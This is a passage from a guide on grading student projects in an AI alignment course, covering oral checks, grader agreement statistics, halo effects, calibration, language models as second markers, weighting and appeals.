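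Barba and Stegner first tried to give extra time discreetly. Everyone in the group saw the same timer, and the grader quietly kept watching students with accommodations for another minute or two. One student complained and said they would rather see the extra time. For the second exam, staff used a visibly different timer for each of these students, with the student's agreement. Individual appointments avoid the problem because no classmates are there to notice. Sarne and colleagues' system read the names from a list supplied by the course and gave those students 19 minutes instead of 16, so nobody had to ask on the day. With human examiners, staff can book a longer appointment in advance, and a student who needs 50% more time gets 22 or 23 minutes for the same five questions.

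### Fluent bluffing

Some students can talk convincingly about work they barely understand. Suppose a student knows half the project and can bluff through one in five of the questions they don't know. Bluffing raises their chance of getting any one question right from 50% to 60%, and their chance of getting at least four out of five right from 19% to 34%.

In Sarne and colleagues' exams, students who typed more words got higher oral scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44 across the three assignments. Long answers may help students bluff, but students who know more also have more to say. When the researchers controlled for length, the correlation between oral scores on the last assignment and students' average grades was still 0.35, down from 0.42. The possibility that length inflates scores is a good reason for examiners to give a short correct answer full marks, and to score each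 answer separately so that a confident manner or a good poster talk doesn't influence the other marks.

The best protection is to ask questions whose answers the examiner can check. A student defending a choice can talk about "robustness" for two minutes, but one predicting whether a rate will rise has to commit to an answer that can be checked against the script. Follow-up questions also help. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a rehearsed answer breaks down after one or two of them, which is plausible, though they haven't tested it. Sarne and colleagues describe a student who claimed that a loop in their own script would keep running, although the code contained a command to stop it. The student then asked for a different question because they hadn't written that line. Another student, whose code looked strongly machine-generated, explained it step by step and scored 92.

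An AI system could feed a student the answers to most of these questions through an earpiece. Ipeirotis and Rizakos, whose students took the exam at home, admit that they can't fully prevent this. Cheating this way is harder when the student meets the examiner in person or has to edit the code while the examiner watches.

### Separate questions for each member of a group

The two students in the example project may have divided the work, with one preparing the data and training the models while the other wrote the scoring script. If each understands only their own half and they answer questions together, they can get everything right. Each would have a 19% chance of passing if examined separately on the whole project. Even if each knew a random half instead, together they would know about 75% of the project and have a 63% chance of passing.

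Shared questions can also hide a student who understands very little. One of Kannam and colleagues' students said of group interviews, "I pretend like I know what they are talking about." Teaching assistants who interviewed students individually thought that they could judge understanding better and that no student's grade depended on a partner. For the last interview, the staff tried pairing students for company, but gave each one a separate question and allowed only a little collaboration.

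Even in separate appointments, the two partners should get different questions, because the first can tell the second what to expect. Each set should cover both partners' work, though graders can reasonably expect more detail on the student's own part. For example, the student who trained the models should know which settings differed between the two runs, but only needs to explain what counts as a misaligned answer in their partner's scoring script and how a faulty judge could change the result.

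## How consistent are the marks, and how should they be combined?

By this stage, the students in the example project may have marks for their design, reporting, write-up, code and oral answers, and several members of staff may have given them. Before adding the marks up, staff need to know how much each one depends on who gave it.

The simplest check is for two graders to mark the same projects and count how often they agree, but graders who pass nearly everyone will often agree by luck. Suppose each passes 16 of 20 projects, and they reach the same verdict on 16. Their raw agreement is 80%. If each had handed out passes at random, both would pass a given project 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 32 points that the graders achieved:

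κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

An agreement score of 0.38 is poor on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each grader fails four projects, but they agree on only two of these failures, so four groups would pass or fail depending on who marked them.

Kappa also depends on the pass rate. If each grader had passed 10 projects and they had still agreed on 16, kappa would be 0.60, because chance agreement would be only 50%. Twenty projects are also too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. In a small course, staff will learn more from reading the four disputed projects than from kappa.

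For marks from 0 to 4, graders can use quadratic weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement of two levels as four times as serious as a disagreement of one. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a common set of labels in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 good. They also warn against treating correlation as agreement. If one grader always marks one level below another, their marks correlate perfectly but never match. In *Examining Statistical Methods for Interrater Reliability* (2024), staff testing a rubric for a graduate capstone project found that the choice of statistic can change whether a rubric seems reliable. A course should therefore choose its statistic before it sees the marks.

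### One rubric for many kinds of research

Alignment projects vary a lot, so instructors might question whether one rubric can cover them all. *Examining Design and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Rubric Measuring Research Quality* (Bresciani, Oakleaf and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial of a single rubric on 204 student presentations at a university symposium, in subjects from the performing arts to biophysics. About 167 judges scored organisation, originality, significance, discussion and delivery from 1 to 5. Nearly all the judges had only a sheet of instructions as training. The researchers measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well the average scores from one panel of judges would correlate with those from another panel of the same size. The median across 41 sessions was 0.76, above the usual standard of 0.7.

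This is encouraging for a panel, but most course projects have one grader. If a session had five equally reliable judges, an alpha of 0.76 would imply a correlation between any two of them of only about

0.76 / (5 − 4 × 0.76) ≈ 0.39.

The sessions had between three and seven judges, which would put the figure between about 0.5 and 0.3. Alpha also doesn't measure differences in severity, so a harsh judge and a generous one can look perfectly consistent. Alpha was negative in three sessions, and in each the researchers could identify one judge whose removal would have greatly improved it.

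The judges scored ten-minute talks, not written reports. The rubric would also need changes for an alignment course, because its lowest level for originality includes duplicating previous work, so a careful replication could get 1 out of 5 on that criterion.

### Why the write-up should come before the oral check

Two graders can also agree because the same irrelevant thing impressed them both. In a halo effect, a good or bad impression of a student in one task affects the mark for another. *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (Malouff, Stein and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 159 academics, graduate students and other experienced graders. Some first marked a video of a student giving a good talk, some marked a poor talk by the same student, and some saw no talk. All then marked the writing quality of the same short email by that student.

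Graders who saw the good talk gave the email 3.4 points more out of 100 than those who saw the poor one, and the group that saw neither fell in between. The effect was small and the evidence for it isn't strong. The trend across the three groups was significant (p = 0.03) in a one-tailed test, after the researchers moved three extreme scores closer to the rest. Without that adjustment p was 0.049, and the direct comparison between good and poor talks was no longer significant. The group sizes in the paper add up to 178, not 159. But an earlier experiment by Malouff with psychology graders found a similar gap of 4.2 points, so the effect is probably real. The student was also better dressed in the good video, so it isn't clear whether her appearance or her answer influenced the graders.

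A gap of 3 or 4 points is enough to move some projects across a grade boundary, and avoiding it takes almost no effort. Graders should mark the write-up and record the mark before the oral check. Students can label the write-up with a number instead of their names, although a teaching assistant who approved the proposal will still recognise the project.

The halo effect could also work in the other direction, if an examiner who admired the write-up mistakes a vague answer for a good one. Examiners need the code and results to prepare their questions, but they don't need to see the marks. If a course has two examiners, each can question the students whose write-ups the other marked. Two people then have to read every project, which is manageable if the write-up is one page long.

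### Calibration and double marking

In a calibration session, graders mark the same examples separately and then compare their reasons. Advance HE's *Who is involved in calibration?* describes the aim as agreeing on whether each example meets the required standard by making everyone's reasons explicit. The University of Bristol's *Marking practices* calls for a similar exercise, "benchmarking", before marking begins.

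In the example project, such a session could settle a disagreement about the score for controls. The better of the project's two summaries says that one model had 4,000 training examples and the other 4,200. On the scale for controls, a student gets a 3 for naming a difference between the models and explaining how it could have affected the result. One grader might give a 3 because the summary includes the numbers. Another might give a 2 because the students used them only to show that the benign data had loaded and never considered whether extra training could change the rate. The level description supports the 2, and after ten minutes' discussion the staff could add a sentence to the rubric saying that reporting the totals isn't enough.

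Three old projects are probably enough for a first session, if one has a striking result but weak controls and another has a careful null result. The graders should then mark a fourth project separately, to see whether the discussion brought their marks closer together. Graders who helped write the rubric may still mark inconsistently. Bresciani and colleagues identified eight judges whose removal would have made the scores more consistent. Three of them had been on the team that designed the rubric, compared with only about one in eight of all the judges.

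Calibration doesn't help when a grader misses something in a particular project. A course can address this with double-blind marking, in which a second grader marks the work without seeing the first grader's marks or comments. If two graders' marks correlate at 0.39, as in the five-judge calculation, the average of two graders' marks would correlate at about 0.56 with the average from another two. Marking 30 projects a second time at 40 minutes each would take 20 hours, the same as the oral checks for the whole class. It may be enough to double-mark six projects chosen at random, along with every fail and every project close to a grade boundary.

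LSE's *Marking and moderation* warns that markers often settle a disagreement by splitting the difference, which pulls marks towards the middle. This is reasonable when two graders are one level apart on a matter of judgement. It makes no sense if one gives 4 for the code and the other gives 0 because the script loaded the same adapter twice, since a 2 would be wrong whether or not the script did that. A simple rule is to average marks that are one level apart and to have the graders open the files together when the gap is larger.

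### Can a language model be the second marker?

Language models can mark reports very cheaply, and many researchers have compared their marks with human ones. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies up to August 2025 and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. Most of those studies were of essays written for language learning. More recent studies have tested newer models on work closer to an alignment project.

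The closest study is *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026). Seven models marked 56 projects by statistics undergraduates, who had chosen their own question, found data and written a paper. On average, every model marked lower than the human teaching assistants, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average, but its marks had the lowest correlation with theirs, at 0.46. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower than the assistants on average, but its marks had the highest correlation, at 0.74. A course could correct Opus's severity by adding a constant to every mark, but this wouldn't make Haiku's marks track the assistants' more closely.

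Alexander also made seven copies of a high-scoring project written by a model, planted one fault in each, and had every model mark each copy three times. The table shows five of the faults.

| Planted fault | Average mark | Similar fault in the example project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 14% | Invented judge scores |
| The paper describes an adjustment that the code leaves out | 90% | The write-up says the benign data was mixed in, but the script skips it |
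| Wrong headline result | 92% | The write-up reports 7% instead of 17% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% | A checking script that opens the training file but never counts the examples |
| A causal claim based on an association | 93% | The students credit the benign content when the extra training could explain the drop |

Only the invented data changed the score much, and Haiku gave even that copy 100%. The other faults lowered the score by 5 points or less. When a model marked the same project three times, its scores typically differed by almost 4 points, so a grader could easily mistake the effect of a wrong headline result for ordinary noise. The test covered only one project, but these are among the faults that a grader of alignment projects most needs to catch.

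Using several models doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best weighted kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and averaging the models' marks did not reliably improve on the best single model. All three models squeezed marks towards the middle, putting two assignments about 3 points apart where human markers put them 10 points apart. They all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models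 for automated assignment assessment*, found the same pattern in more than 6,000 programming submissions, where the models were close to their own consensus but agreed only moderately with teachers. These results are a reason to be cautious about panels of models like the one Ipeirotis and Rizakos used for their oral exams.

Human markers are an imperfect standard too. Corsi and colleagues cite studies of British psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers on compulsory units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model at Cambridge had a rank correlation of 0.67, which falls within that range. But the models' marks also rose with sentence complexity, which had no detectable relationship with the human marks. Students could therefore get higher marks from a model by using a chatbot to make their prose more elaborate, without improving their experiment.

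In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (Abreu, Suárez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 marked 57 reports on a physics experiment. The rank correlation with instructors' marks was only 0.38, and the average difference was about 1 point out of 10. Many of the model's unsupported comments came from equations and graphs that the software had failed to turn into text. If the main evidence in a write-up is one small figure, the model also needs the numbers plotted in it.

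Staff who still want to try a model should be careful about what else is in its context. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, found that a model's marks for graduate reading reports shifted significantly when its earlier grading stayed in the same session, so each report should have a new session. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution. If a grader put Kaczér and colleagues' 4.42% in the instructions, the model might similarly use that published result as an answer key and mark down students whose results differ.

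For now, a model is best used to suggest where to look, as in code review. The grader should mark the project first, and change the mark only after opening the file the model flagged. A course that wants to rely on the model more should test it on past projects, including copies with planted faults, such as a script that loads one adapter twice. The test should check whether the model gives the faulty copies lower marks.

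### How weights can reverse a ranking

Even perfectly consistent marks can produce an unfair grade if the course combines them badly. For example, two projects might be marked from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Project A has a striking result but weak controls, like the project whose group trained each model once and claimed that benign data halves misalignment. Project B has sound controls and an informative null result.

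| Criterion | Project A | Project B | Weights that reward results | Weights that ignore results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 4 | 20% | 35% |
| Reporting | 2 | 4 | 10% | 25% |
| Write-up | 4 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Code | 3 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome | 4 | 1 | 30% | 0% |
| Total for A | | | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total for B | | | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The graders gave the same marks in both cases, so the winner changed only because the weights did. Under the first set, B's perfect marks for design and reporting don't make up for a result that its students didn't control. Outcome counts for 30% in that set, but A would win with any weight on outcome above 16% if the other four weights kept their proportions.

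A teacher might object that researchers do value discoveries, and that students will choose dull, safe questions if results earn nothing. Markers can partly address this by giving design marks for choosing a question whose answer would matter whatever the result. A course can also give a separate prize for the most surprising finding, as BlueDot did, without letting it affect anyone's grade.

*Analyzing the technical quality of a rubric*, a study of a regional science fair, found that the scores for methods and analysis predicted the overall quality score that judges gave each project. This limited evidence suggests that experienced judges of student research already put the most weight on how students did the work, at least when a rubric asks about it, but it doesn't show that 35% is the right weight.

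A criterion's published weight can also differ from its real influence. Code is worth 20% of the mark, but both projects score 3 for it, so it does not separate them. If nearly every group in a class gets a 3 for code, the other criteria decide the ranking. Staff can check for this after the first year by looking at the spread of marks on each criterion.

Adding several criteria makes the total more consistent if the grader's errors on them are unrelated. If each mark is typically wrong by 0.6 of a level, the total under the second set of weights is typically wrong by about 0.3. But if a halo effect shifts every mark by the same amount, the total is typically wrong by the full 0.6.

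### Should the oral check be a component or a gate?

If the oral check counts for a fixed share of the grade, say 20%, a student who hands in a perfect project but can't answer any questions about it still gets 80%. A student could therefore have an AI agent do all the work and get a high grade without understanding the project.

The alternative is a gate, where a pass leaves the project mark unchanged and a fail caps it. The table compares the two methods for students whose project earned 90%. The gate requires four right answers out of five, allows one retake with new questions, and caps the grade at 50% after a second fail. The chances come from the simple model used earlier for oral questions.

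| The student knows | Average grade with a 20% component | Grade with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the project | 72% | 50% |
| Half of it | 82% | 90% with a 34% chance, otherwise 50% |
| 90% of it | 90% | 90% with a 99% chance, otherwise 50% |

The gate works much better for the first student than for the second, whose mark depends heavily on luck because one more right answer can be worth 40 points. A staged cap is less abrupt. Students with four or five right answers keep their mark, those with two or three can get at most 70%, and those with none or one can get at most 50%. On a single attempt, a student who knows 90% of the project would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of facing the lowest cap, and a student who knows half would have a 19% chance.

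Any gate also needs a check against false alarms. Alexander's rubric gave a project zero overall for certain faults, such as using simulated data in the main paper. Four first drafts by other models got zero from Haiku but not from any of the other six graders. A human examiner can make a similar mistake, so a second member of staff should read the notes or listen to a recording before a cap takes effect. For a course running oral checks for the first time, a 20% component is safer because staff can see how consistent the marks are before letting one conversation decide a grade.

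### Individual marks in a group

None of the studies above tested a way of dividing a group's mark. The simplest method that fits the rest of this scheme is to give the design, reporting, write-up and code one shared mark and apply the oral cap to each student separately, so that nobody loses marks because their partner failed the oral check. If the two students in the example project earned a shared 90%, and one passed the oral check while the other failed it twice, the first would get 90% and the second 50%.

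This doesn't reward a student who did nearly all the work. Staff could ask partners to rate each other's contribution, but friends may agree to give each other full marks, and a student who has fallen out with a partner can rate them unfairly low. The line in the write-up about who did what is a better starting point. If a student's oral answers contradict it, staff should talk to both partners before changing either mark.

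### Appeals, and marks that disagree

Students can appeal sensibly only if they can see why they got a mark. For each criterion, the grader should record the level and the evidence for it, such as a line in the log or a sentence in the write-up. If a student appeals, a second grader re-marks the disputed criterion without seeing the original mark.

Appeals are a poor way to measure how good the marking is. Zhou and colleagues treated low grades that students hadn't challenged as reliable signs of weak work, which is reasonable as a rough check in a course where appeals are common. But some students with unfair marks never appeal, because they don't know the rules or don't want to annoy the staff. Hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high, so appeals will correct harsh errors but not generous ones, and staff need to re-mark a few top projects as well.

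The hardest cases are those where the results of the write-up and the oral check conflict, such as when a student has an excellent write-up but gives poor answers. Before applying a cap, the examiner should check whether the questions were mostly about the partner's half of the work, and whether language or nerves affected the answers. The retake can then use written questions and a different examiner. If the answers are still poor, the cap applies because the student hasn't shown understanding. Poor answers don't prove cheating, so staff who suspect misconduct need separate evidence.

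The opposite case is a student who explains the project much better than they wrote about it. Helix and colleagues found that most students did better in conversation than in writing, so this will happen often. The write-up mark should stand, since it measures what the student told readers. The design mark can change only if the conversation leads the grader to evidence in the files. For example, the grader should raise the mark for measurement if the student mentions scoring 50 answers by hand and the log contains those scores, dated before the deadline. Without that record, the mark stays the same, however convincing the student sounded.
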